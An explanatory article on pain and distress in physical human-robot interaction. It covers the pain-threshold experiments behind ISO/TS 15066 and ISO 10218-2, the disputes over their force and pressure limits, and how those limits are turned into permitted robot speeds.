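# Detecting pain and distress when robots touch people

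## What counts as hurting someone, and what can a robot measure?

Physical human-robot interaction is the part of robotics that deals with machines touching people. For decades the field hardly considered pain, because fences and cages kept factory workers away from moving robot arms. Engineers now build robots that share a bench with a worker, bend a patient's stiff knee or help someone into a coat, and these robots touch people both on purpose and by accident. Detecting pain means working out from the robot's sensor data whether a contact hurts the person. Designers either keep the robot's push below the level at which volunteers in experiments began to report pain, or equip the robot to pick up signs of pain in the person's face, voice, movements or muscles. Much of the difficulty is that a robot can't measure the experience of pain directly and has access only to its causes and outward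 effects.

The machines fall into four groups. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial robot arms that companies use without a fence, so the arm may touch the person working beside it. Rehabilitation robots move injured or weakened limbs through exercises that a therapist would otherwise guide by hand. Care robots help people dress, wash, eat or get out of bed. *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary (number 8373) from the International Organization for Standardization, defines humanoids as robots that have a body, a head and limbs and look and move like humans. Some makers intend their humanoids for homes.

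### Discomfort, pain, injury and distress

The most widely used definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles the experience such damage brings. The task force that wrote the definition distinguished pain from nociception, the nervous system's activity in response to a harmful stimulus, and said that pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". So even a sensor wired into a nerve could not establish on its own whether someone is in pain.

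When a machine presses slowly on a person's forearm, the person feels only pressure at first, then discomfort, a sensation they dislike but would not yet call pain. The pain onset threshold is the force or pressure at which the person first reports that the contact hurts, and the pain tolerance is the highest they are willing to bear. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, explained the two points in terms of robot use: at onset a person would go on using the robot despite the pain, and at tolerance they would want to get away from it. The two points can be far apart. When the team pressed a broad, soft pad into the forearm muscle of 40 healthy men in their twenties, three quarters had reported pain by about 45 newtons (N), and three quarters had reached their tolerance by about 236 N.

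Unlike pain and distress, which are states of mind, injury is a state of the tissue, such as a graze, a bruise, a cut or a broken bone. Pain and injury often occur together, and limits for robots rely on the idea that pain comes first. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explicitly state this as an assumption of their experiment in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* similarly justifies limits at the pain threshold on the ground that pain is the first form of stress when an outside force acts on human tissue.

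There is decent evidence that pain comes before injury, at least in healthy adults. Han and colleagues pressed on 29 places on each man's body, increasing the pressure at each until he could tolerate no more. A small number of men had redness or bruising, and a specialist concluded that none of them needed hospital treatment. Strong pain without lasting damage is therefore common. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia and chronic low-back pain among conditions in which people hurt without any demonstrable bodily damage, and pain can also continue after a wound has healed. A light touch from a robot may badly hurt someone with this kind of pain.

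Injury without pain is the more worrying case for anyone who relies on pain limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact between people and moving machine parts, bases its limits partly on measured pain but warns that some people can still get minor injuries such as bruises. Some people also feel less than others. Long-standing diabetes, for example, can deaden the nerves of the feet, so that a person injures a foot without noticing. Han and colleagues excluded volunteers with diabetes, diseases of the nervous system or abnormal sensation, as a careful trial would, but this means their evidence that pain precedes injury comes from the people most likely to feel pain first.

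Distress is fear, upset or discomfort that a person shows, with or without pain, and it can occur without any touch. A patient may stiffen when a robot arm moves over the bed, and a worker may spend a whole shift bracing for a bump that never comes. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the technical specification for cobots known as ISO/TS 15066, requires designers to consider possible stress, fatigue or lack of concentration from working with the robot. This is a design consideration that no limit on force or pressure can capture.

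Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* whether safety means preventing only physical injury or also pain and discomfort. The answer probably depends on the robot. Pain is an unwanted by-product of a cobot's work, but some rehabilitation robots have to cause some pain to be effective. In *Pain State Classification of Stiff Knee Joint Using Electromyogram*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2025) studied patients whose knees had stiffened after a fracture. The therapist has to bend the joint far enough to pull apart tissue that has stuck together. Bending that causes no pain achieves little, and bending too far risks a second injury, so the exercise aims for a pain of three on a scale from 0 to 10. A detector for such a robot has to recognise a particular amount of pain, which is harder than detecting whether there is any.

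### Force and pressure

Force is the total push, in newtons. Pressure is the push on each unit of skin, in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), and it equals the force divided by the area of contact:

pressure = force ÷ contact area

A robot pushing with 50 N, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes, puts twenty times as much pressure on the skin through a small rounded tip as through a larger padded surface. If the tip's contact area is 0.5 cm², about as wide as a pencil, the pressure is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 N/cm². If the padded surface's contact area is 10 cm², a disc about three and a half centimetres across, the pressure is 50 ÷ 10 = 5 N/cm².

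Dividing force by area gives only the average pressure. If the padded surface presses on the arm at an angle, its rim may carry most of the load, and the pressure there will be far above 5 N/cm².

A robot that touches people has to keep every contact under two limits, one on force (the total push) and one on pressure (the push per unit of skin area). Han and colleagues used two probes because both matter: a small hard one that hurts through pressure and a wide rubber one that hurts through force. On the forearm muscle, three quarters of the men had reported pain by about 70 N/cm² under the small probe, so the pencil-sized tip in the example, at 100 N/cm², would probably have hurt most of them. Three quarters had also reported pain by about 45 N under the wide probe, so a broad push of 50 N would probably have hurt most of them too, even at low pressure. A wide load squeezes the muscle beneath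 the skin even when it doesn't hurt the surface.

A robot that presses with little force can still hurt someone if the contact area is small. Cobots have rounded edges that keep the pressure down, but Zanella and colleagues point out that a gripper or a sharp workpiece at the end of the arm can undo this. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who worked on technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, asked whether an application is acceptable if the robot itself is weak enough to be safe but is handling a knife. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for industrial robot applications (number 10218-2), avoids the term "collaborative robot". Under the standard, only an application, meaning the arm together with its tool, workpiece and task, can count as collaborative. "Cobot" is still a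 common and convenient label for the arm, but it does not guarantee that contact with the arm will be painless.

### Quasi-static and transient contact

How much a push hurts also depends on how long it lasts and whether the person can move away. When someone walks into a half-open door, they feel a knock and their shoulder swings back. But if someone's fingers are in a drawer while another person leans on it, the fingers can't move away and the force continues.

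The door is an example of transient contact, a brief bump after which the body part is free to recoil. A robot arm that knocks a worker's elbow in passing makes the same kind of contact. The drawer is an example of quasi-static contact, which is slow or sustained and typically traps the body part, as when a gripper presses a hand against a tabletop. A single accident can involve both. Zanella and colleagues describe a typical collision as a short impact followed by a longer phase, in which the robot either pushes the person along or crushes the body part against a wall or table. In ISO/TS 15066, the transient phase lasts less than half a second.

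These definitions don't clearly classify a brief pinch. Suppose a robot catches a hand against a table, detects the collision and backs away within a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper on conflicting readings of that specification, note that the specification's opening definitions sort contacts by whether the body part can recoil, while later passages also use duration. The pinch is quasi-static by the first criterion, because the hand could not move, but looks transient by the second, because it ended so quickly. Kirschner and colleagues list five ways a safety engineer might assess such a pinch, some of which allow the robot to move faster than others. They recommend asking separately whether the body part can move away and how long the load lasts, which seems right. Many modern cobots back off automatically after a collision, so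 brief pinches are not unusual.

The pair also leaves out rubbing. ISO's draft report on machinery adds a category of sliding contact, where part of the force runs along the skin instead of straight into it. A care robot pulling a tight sleeve over an arm would produce this kind of contact, which might injure fragile skin even at a modest force.

### Three kinds of evidence

A robot can draw on the load it applies, on the person's behaviour and on signals from the person's body.

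The load is the easiest to obtain. A robot can measure or estimate how hard it is pushing from the first instant of contact, and its designers can calculate that force and set limits on it before anyone comes near the machine. But the load doesn't show how the particular person being touched is affected. A force limit summarises what a group of volunteers reported, and this person may hurt well below it. Some tasks have no fixed limit. Zheng and colleagues explain that the angle at which pain in a stiff knee reaches level three increases as the training works, so nobody can program it beforehand.

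Behavioural signs of pain appear in a person's face, voice, words and movement, such as a lowered brow, a gasp, "ow, stop" or an arm jerking back. They are useful because they come from the individual. But they come late, because people react only once the contact has begun to hurt. They are also ambiguous, because people grimace with effort and some keep a straight face through a good deal of pain.

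Body signals include heart rate, pupil size, muscle activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Surface electromyography (EMG) records muscle activity through electrodes on the skin. Zheng and colleagues chose it for their knee patients because they expected the muscles that straighten the leg to tighten involuntarily against a painful bend, even if the patient said nothing. Body signals are hard to fake or suppress, but they also respond to things other than pain. Exertion can change the pulse, for instance, and fear can cause sweating. This is partly an advantage for detecting distress, because a fright that involves no force won't appear in a record of loads but may well appear in the person's face or pulse. The signals are less useful when a robot has to tell pain from fright.

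### Self-report as the reference

None of these measurements is of pain itself. Zheng and colleagues say that no sensor can currently measure pain level directly, and that their own method detects a muscular reaction from which a program infers the pain. Researchers usually judge all other signs against self-report, a person's own statement of how much something hurts, often given as a number from 0 to 10.

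In the knee study, an experimenter had the robot bend each patient's knee slowly until the patient reported a pain level of three, and took that angle as the maximum for the session. The robot then repeatedly bent the knee to that angle while electrodes recorded the leg muscles. The researchers labelled recordings from the bending phase "painless" and those from when the robot held the knee at the maximum "pain", then trained a program to tell the two apart. The patients' reports therefore determined which recordings the program was trained to classify as pain. The choice of level three also mattered, because the "painless" recordings included moments when patients would have reported a one or two.

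A detector built this way is accurate to the extent that it agrees with people's reports, so it inherits any errors in them. Two people may mean different things by a rating of "three". Han and colleagues explained pain onset to each volunteer and rehearsed it on a part of the body they would not test, but the thresholds still varied widely between the men. To determine tolerance, they also matched the men's facial expressions to a standard chart of drawn faces, so the reference in that experiment already included a behavioural sign.

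Despite this, researchers still use self-report because pain is a personal experience. During the IASP revision, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues objected that the 1979 definition, which referred to experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, confused being in pain with how others can tell that someone is in pain. The new definition covers only what pain is. The task force's notes advise respecting a person's report of pain, but add that speech is only one of several ways to express pain and that someone who cannot communicate may still be in pain. Infants and many people with advanced dementia cannot report pain in words, so a robot's designers have no self-report from them to check a detector against.

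## Where do the pain limits for robots come from?

The best-founded pain limits for robots come from tests in which a machine pressed on or struck volunteers, who said when it hurt. Most of the evidence comes from six studies in Germany and South Korea, which together tested just under 400 adults, fewer than 90 of them women. Where no measurements existed, the committee behind ISO/TS 15066 used values from older literature. Some of those values turned out to be well above the load at which people report pain.

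### Pressing until it hurts

An algometer presses on the body with measured force to find when pain begins. The University of Mainz used one from the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body for Germany's workplace accident insurers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the test. The operator seats or stands the volunteer in a rigid frame and packs vacuum cushions around the body part so that it can't slide away. The operator then lines up a plunger with a chosen spot on the skin. The Mainz plunger ended in a well-rounded square of 14 by 14 millimetres. The machine pushes the plunger forward so that the force climbs by 2 to 5 N every second. The volunteer feels only pressure at first, and presses a button when it becomes painful. A sensor records the total force throughout, and a thin film on the plunger's face records how the pressure spreads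 over the skin. The readings at the button press are that person's thresholds for force and peak pressure.

The force has to rise slowly because people take a moment to react. A half-second delay adds 2.5 N to the reading if the force rises at 5 N per second, but 25 N if it rises at 50 N per second, which is more than it took to cause pain in the chewing muscle for most of the Mainz volunteers.

The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg ran a similar test, but with a crank that the operator turned by hand. The volunteer held a switch in its middle position to keep the crank connected. Pushing the switch all the way made the rod spring back at once. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds over headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles just before the load arrived. The operator repeated each test at least three times, with at least 45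 seconds of rest between repetitions.

An algometer imitates quasi-static contact. To imitate transient contact, the Magdeburg researchers swung a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, starting gently and making each swing 0.05 metres per second faster (0.01 for the head) until the person said "stop". A swing can't be stopped at the moment it starts to hurt, so the threshold lies somewhere between the last painless swing and the first painful one. The researchers recorded the midpoint. For example, if a blow of 100 N was painless and the next, at 110 N, hurt, they recorded 105 N. If even the fastest swing, about 1.25 metres per second, didn't hurt, they recorded the force of that swing, which underestimates the person's threshold.

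### What Mainz measured and what the standard borrowed

The Mainz researchers finished their study in 2014, and DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives the main results. The team tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body in three rounds. Of these, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. Half of the volunteers had reported pain by 15 N on the chewing muscle and by 58 N on the pad of the index finger.

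Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the finger pad, one volunteer in ten had reported pain by 35 N and nine in ten by 102 N, almost three times as much. The ratio on the chewing muscle was about the same. Age made little difference, but men and metalworkers had higher thresholds. The Magdeburg researchers later found no significant difference in thresholds between people who worked in industry and people who didn't.

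Before the Mainz study, according to DGUV, limits came from literature reviews and scattered laboratory tests and served only as guide values. The pressure limits for quasi-static contact in ISO/TS 15066 come from the Mainz data. Because the team used only a small, fairly hard plunger, these limits strictly apply only where a narrow part of the robot traps someone. The committee also needed limits for blunt surfaces and impacts, but nobody had measured those across the whole body, so it estimated them from the literature and marked them preliminary.

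Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, traced the preliminary limits to sources on the onset of injury as well as pain. The committee set the impact limits at twice the pinching limits, so the limit for a thigh is 220 N when a robot traps it and 440 N when a robot bumps it.

### The later experiments

DGUV also paid for the Magdeburg work, which was meant to replace the preliminary limits. Fraunhofer engineers and physicians from Otto von Guericke University ran three rounds of tests between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and Pliske (2019) published the full protocol and data in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* is a later analysis. The researchers tested 112 people, 68 of them men, and collected about 29,000 readings. They used an aluminium block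 like the Mainz plunger and a soft foam disc, 30 millimetres across, that stood in for a blunt robot surface. They pressed each one slowly against the body, and also struck the body with it, at 28 of the 29 points in ISO/TS 15066.

The physicians ruled out testing the remaining point, the neck muscle, because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close by and a blow there might have made a volunteer faint and fall. The team estimated the neck limits instead. In 2019 they multiplied the chewing muscle's limit by 1.1, which gave 30 N/cm² for pinching with the block. For the later analysis they multiplied the temple's limit by 1.2, which doubled the proposed neck limit to 60 N/cm².

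The number of people tested in Magdeburg varied by test. About 40 people took the slow test with the foam disc on most of the body, and 20 or 40 took the impact tests on most points. Only 11 took the slow test with the aluminium block, because the researchers had planned that group just as a check on the Mainz results.

Kyung Hee University in South Korea ran three studies, all on men. In 2019, Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 points on the body. Their machine pressed slowly, at one millimetre per second, with a block the same size as the one in Mainz, although the paper's title mentions collisions. In 2022, Han and colleagues measured pain onset and tolerance in 40 men, and the forearm figures in the previous section come from that experiment. The third study, in 2024, tested impacts on 37 men.

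The table shows the pressure, in N/cm², by which three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain from slow pressing with a small, hard probe.

| Body point | Mainz, 100 adults (the ISO/TS 15066 limit) | Park and colleagues, 90 men | Han and colleagues in 2022, 40 men | Magdeburg, 11 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 124 | 61 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 91 | 39 | 50 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 234 | 148 | 170 |
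| Thigh muscle | 250 | 94 | 71 | 70 |
| Middle of the shin | 220 | 145 | 87 | 130 |

The Mainz value for the back of the hand, where there is little flesh over the bone, is within the range of the others. Its value for the thigh is more than three and a half times the Magdeburg value.

Behrens and Pliske noticed that the Mainz and Magdeburg results differed mostly in pressure, and much less in the total force at which volunteers reported pain. If the Mainz volunteers had been less sensitive to pain, or had waited longer before pressing the button, their forces would have been higher too. This suggests that the difference came from how the two teams measured or processed pressure.

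The Mainz team's pressure and force thresholds appear to conflict most clearly at the abdomen. The 90th percentile there, the pressure by which nine in ten participants had reported pain, was 335 N/cm². *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* argues that soft belly tissue should spread the load fairly evenly over the plunger. If at least one square centimetre of the plunger carried the load, the total force would have to be around 335 N, yet the Mainz team reported a force threshold of 36 N.

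Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressure limits don't represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they urged standards bodies to adopt their own Magdeburg figures instead. The case against the Mainz limits looks strong for soft tissue, particularly as Park and colleagues also found much lower values there. But the Magdeburg figures have problems too. The pressure film left gaps at the rounded corners of the block, and the team filled them with estimates that they lacked the resources to check by computer simulation. The team also tested only eleven people, and the statistical uncertainty in the forehead value of about 110 N/cm² runs from 57 to 252. The 2019 report gave a shin limit of 210 N/cm², read straight from the measurements, but the later analysis fitted a smooth curve to the same eleven people's data, adjusted it for the share of men, and arrived at 130.

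The results of the two Kyung Hee studies also differ from each other, by a factor of two on the forehead and abdomen. Both studies and the Magdeburg one called their result a pain threshold, but they defined it differently, which probably explains part of the difference. In 2019 the men were to stop at four or five on a ten-point scale, which the experimenters likened to half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. In 2022 they were to report when pressure became mild pain. The Magdeburg volunteers stopped at "slight" pain.

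### Blunt surfaces and impacts

Some of the preliminary force limits agree with measurements better than others. This table shows the force, in newtons, at which three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain when a wide, soft probe pressed on them slowly.

| Body point | ISO/TS 15066 limit, from older literature | Han and colleagues in 2022, 40 men | Magdeburg, about 40 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
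| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 37 | 60 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 45 | 100 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 87 | 140 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 96 | 150 |
| Middle of the shin | 130 | 94 | 150 |

For muscle, the borrowed limits are well above both sets of measurements. A robot could press on someone's belly with 110 N and comply with the specification, although three quarters of the Magdeburg volunteers had reported pain by about 60 N. For the hand and the shin, the borrowed limits are slightly below the Magdeburg results. The Korean men reported pain at lower forces than the mixed group in Magdeburg at every point in the table, even though men generally have higher thresholds than women. The two teams used different probes and instructions, and either could explain the difference.

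Impact limits are harder to determine. The Magdeburg team found that people can take more force in a brief blow than in a slow squeeze, on average 1.8 times as much with the foam disc. The committee's decision to double the limits for impacts was therefore a fair guess for the body as a whole, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across body parts.

In a 2024 Korean study, Han and colleagues swung a pendulum of about 13 kilograms at the upper arm and thigh at speeds of 0.8 to 2 metres per second. They used two metal shapes that resemble the outsides of industrial robots, a cylinder with a radius of 40 millimetres and a wedge with an edge radius of 5 millimetres. Unlike the Magdeburg team, they left the body part free to move. Three quarters of the men had reported pain on the upper arm by 272 N with the cylinder and 168 N with the wedge, compared with 115 N in Magdeburg and an ISO/TS 15066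 limit of 300 N. On the thigh, the values were 311 N with the cylinder and 255 N with the wedge, compared with 204 N in Magdeburg and a limit of 440 N.

The researchers attributed the difference between the two teams' results mainly to the Magdeburg tests, where people were strapped down and the contact area was smaller. The wedge and the cylinder gave very different results on the same men's arms, so one force limit per body part can't suit every robot.

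### From a group of volunteers to one number

Volunteers' pain thresholds vary widely, but a limit has to be a single number. ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile, or third quartile, of those thresholds. This means that about three people in four would already have reported pain by the time the load reached the limit.

When a robot presses slowly at the limit, most people would feel slight pain, although the rule that robots must stay below the pain threshold might suggest otherwise. Few people would probably find it much worse than that, but this is not certain, because the most sensitive volunteers reach their pain thresholds at a fraction of the limit.

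The Magdeburg team's formula shows how much depends on the choice of percentile and on who is in the group. They fitted a curve to the data for each body part, and the limit follows from

ln(limit) = β₀ + β₁ × m + α × ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, m is the share of men in the group, and q is the chosen percentile as a fraction, such as 0.75. The other three numbers come from the data. β₀ sets the general level, β₁ measures how much higher men's thresholds are than women's, and α measures how widely people differ. For the thigh muscle under the foam disc, β₀ is 4.39, β₁ is 0.38 and α is 0.29. With m at 0.7 and q at 0.75, the formula gives about 145 N. The team calculated 142 N and rounded it to a limit of 140 N.

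The team chose 70% men because most factory workers are men. The formula can also be solved for the share of a group that would have reported pain by a given force. It predicts that about 64% of men and 87% of women would have reported pain by 140 N on the thigh, so a factory with a mostly female workforce that used the same limit would hurt a larger share of its workers at that load. If the team had set q at 0.1, so that only one person in ten would have felt pain at the limit, the thigh limit would have been about 55 N.

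The researchers tested only healthy adults, and DGUV cautions that the Mainz results can't readily be applied to sick people. The limits for the whole body are also based on only 29 points. Pain sensitivity varies over small distances, and the Magdeburg researchers assume that their limits hold only at the points they tested, so most of the skin has no measured value.

### Does a larger contact area always allow more force?

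The two kinds of limit fit together in a simple way, which Behrens and Pliske set out in their report. For a small contact, pressure is what matters, so the permitted force grows in proportion to the area. Once the area is large enough, the force limit takes over and the permitted force stays flat:

permitted force = the smaller of (pressure limit × contact area) and (force limit)

The Magdeburg limits for the thigh are 70 N/cm² and 140 N. An evenly loaded contact of 1 cm² may therefore carry 70 N, and one of 2 cm² may carry 140 N. Enlarging the contact further leaves the allowed force at 140 N.

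*The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, July 2026) found that the force needed to cause pain does not always rise with contact size. The researchers pressed three aluminium blocks of the same shape, with faces of 7 by 7, 14 by 14 and 24 by 24 millimetres, on six points of the arm and hand of 11 men. The medium block needed the most force to cause pain at all six points. On the upper arm bone just above the elbow (the distal humerus), for example, pain began at a mean of 19.6 N with the smallest block, 63.6 N with the medium block and 32.2 N with the largest.

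The rule predicts the rise in force from the smallest to the medium block, since a larger face spreads the load. The drop from the medium to the largest is surprising, because the largest block has almost three times the area of the medium one yet hurt at half the force. Its average pressure when pain began was under 6 N/cm², against about 32 for the medium block. Even the lowest pressure limit proposed for this spot is far above 6 N/cm², and the lowest force limit is 70 N. A robot pressing with the largest block at 40 N would therefore comply with both limits, if pressure is averaged over the block, and still exceed the average man's pain threshold.

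To find out where the pain arose, the researchers repeated the tests after numbing the skin with an anaesthetic cream. Numbing made no clear difference with the medium block, but with the smallest and largest blocks it raised the force needed to cause pain at every point. On the distal humerus, the largest block now hurt at a mean of 77.4 N instead of 32.2 N. So most of the pain from the largest block had come from the skin, which is odd because a broad contact should mainly squeeze the muscle beneath. A hard, flat block that wide may not sit evenly on a rounded arm, so its edge may dig in. The researchers did not propose a mechanism and said the question needs further study.

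The result calls for caution because the group was small, the operator knew which block was in use, and there was no comparison group with a dummy cream. The researchers also admit that the operator couldn't keep the force rising steadily by hand. Each man's three repeat readings typically varied by only about 14%, so the pattern isn't random noise within individuals.

But 63.6 N is high for the medium block. An identical block hurt the earlier Magdeburg group of 11 at a mean of 37.5 N on the same spot. That group included five women, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. The largest block's 32.2 N is only slightly below 37.5 N. The soft foam disc, which is larger still, hurt the earlier group at a mean of 59 N, so softness and fit probably matter along with size. A designer can't assume that a bigger hard surface permits more force, though a bigger padded one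 may. Until someone repeats the experiment with more people, testing the actual surface is safer than relying on its area.

### Is the onset of pain the right place to stop?

The Fraunhofer researchers were concerned early on that limits set at pain onset would keep forces so low that robots would be slow and less useful, as Demaitre (2016) reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*. In their later analysis, they wrote that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins.

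To plan the pendulum tests, the team used a simplified model in which the peak force of an impact is roughly the speed times the square root of the product of the robot's moving mass and the stiffness of the flesh. For a given mass and body part, force is proportional to speed, so tripling the permitted force would let a robot move about three times as fast. The researchers asked the field to discuss whether future standards should allow somewhat higher loads, such as those at the onset of injury.

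In 2022, Han and colleagues went further and proposed basing limits on pain tolerance. They expected this to make robots more productive at little extra risk, because they saw few skin injuries even when the men they tested reached their tolerance. One or two days later, most of the men were still sore at the base of the neck and on the breastbone, but only when someone pressed there.

Supporters of the pain criterion defend it on practical grounds. Park and colleagues pointed out that nobody has accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and that ethics restricts the experiments that could supply them. The factor of three rests on a few studies. In 2022, the Magdeburg researchers knew of only one pilot study that had looked for the onset of injury in several people, though they have since published work on blunt injuries to the hand and arm. DGUV also regards the occasional bump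 from a cobot as an unpleasant strain, not an injury, and wanted a criterion suited to such low strain.

The stronger argument is that people vary. A factor of three is about the same as the gap between the most and least sensitive tenths of the Mainz volunteers. Pain also doesn't reliably come before injury. The Mainz team found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, on the pelvis, thigh and calf, although every volunteer could stop the machine as soon as it hurt. That is a low rate, about one bruise in 750 tests, and the Magdeburg team saw no injuries, but a worker may come into contact with the same robot many times a day.

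Tripling the limits would also allow a lot of pain. In the 2022 Korean study, three quarters of the young men had reported pain on the thigh by 87 N under the wide probe. By three times that force, 261 N, three quarters of them had said they could bear no more. The margin was larger on the forearm, where three times the onset value is about 135 N and the tolerance value was 236 N. So in some places an injury-based limit would permit contacts that most people refuse to put up with. The men could also end the test whenever they liked, which someone whose leg is trapped by a robot can't do.

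There is a reasonable case for setting limits above pain onset for brief bumps, which end before the person can react, if better injury data confirm the factor of three. The case is much weaker for trapping contacts. People debating the limits also tend to overlook the percentile, which matters almost as much as the criterion.

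## How does a pain limit become a speed limit?

When a moving robot arm bumps into someone, the force can peak about a hundredth of a second after contact, so an engineer who wants to keep that peak under a limit has to choose the arm's speed beforehand. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for cobots, therefore gives both force limits for parts of the body and a formula for the fastest speed at which a robot can hit each part without exceeding that part's limit.

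### The limits by body region

The formula applies to power and force limiting, the operating mode in which a robot may touch people if every contact stays under set limits. In the specification's three other modes, the robot stands still while a person is near, a person leads it by hand, or it slows down and stops as someone approaches.

The committee set force limits for 12 regions of the body and pressure limits for 29 points within them. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for companies that build and check such installations, reproduces the whole list. This is a sample:

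| Body region | Force limit when trapped (N) | Force limit for a bump (N) | Pressure limits when trapped (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no higher limit | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

The pressure limits also double for bumps, except on the face and skull. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

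According to the notes to DGUV's table, the force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too minor to reach the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injury severity. They are not strictly pain limits, which helps explain why volunteers in later studies felt pain well below some of them.

In 2025 the limits moved into the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025. Zanella and colleagues report that its Annex M includes them unchanged. That annex is "informative", meaning it gives guidance, whereas the annex on keeping robots and people apart is "normative", or binding (ISO, 2025). The standard still has legal weight in Europe. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.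 Authorities now presume that a builder who follows them meets the safety requirements they cover.

The newer Magdeburg measurements are not in the 2025 edition. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that they were submitted to the standards committees for the next revision.

### Two masses and a spring

The formula models a collision as two masses that meet along a straight line with a spring between them. One is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that contributes to the collision at the point and in the direction of contact. The other is the effective mass of the body part. The spring represents the flesh, and its stiffness, k, is the force needed per unit of compression.

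Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation in full. Suppose the robot's effective mass, m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H that is at rest. On contact the flesh compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up. Compression is greatest at the instant when both move at the same speed, v*. Momentum is conserved, so

v* = v × m_R ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The robot started with a kinetic energy of ½ m_R v². At the instant of greatest compression, the two lumps together have ½ (m_R + m_H) v*². The difference between these has gone into compressing the flesh, and it simplifies to

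energy in the flesh = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the force limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

The allowed speed rises with the force limit and falls with stiffer flesh or heavier masses. If the person is also moving, v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other.

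ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same result by assuming that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Real collisions usually involve some bounce, so some researchers have doubted the formula. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the load on the flesh peaks when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, before any bounce.

### A forearm in the way

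ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its whole payload, so a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg workpiece has an estimated effective mass of 10 + 2 = 12 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's figures for the body, including a forearm's effective mass of 2 kg and stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, or 40,000 newtons per metre.

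If the arm is free to recoil, the reduced mass is 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/12), or about 1.71 kg. The force limit for a bump is 320 N, so

v = 320 ÷ √(1.71 × 40,000) ≈ 1.22 metres per second

At that speed, roughly walking pace, the robot carries about 9 joules of kinetic energy. Only a seventh of this goes into compressing the flesh, by about 8 millimetres. The rest remains as kinetic energy in the robot and the arm, which then move together at about 1 metre per second. Zanella and colleagues warn that this remaining energy can cause further harm, for example if the arm is thrown against something else.

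If the forearm is resting against a table and can't move away, it behaves as if it had infinite mass, so 1/m_H becomes zero. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 12 kg, seven times as much as before, and all of the robot's energy goes into the flesh. The permitted speed falls by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, to 0.46 metres per second. The lower force limit for trapped body parts, 160 N, halves that to 0.23 metres per second.

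The same arithmetic for other body regions, with the same 12 kg robot, gives these speeds:

| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free to recoil (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 40 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Hand and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
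| Thigh and knee | 50 | 75 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The permitted robot speed is highest for a free hand and, apart from the face, lowest for a trapped one. A free hand is so light that the robot easily pushes it aside, but a tabletop behind the hand removes that protection. Hands are also the body parts most likely to be near a gripper and a table.

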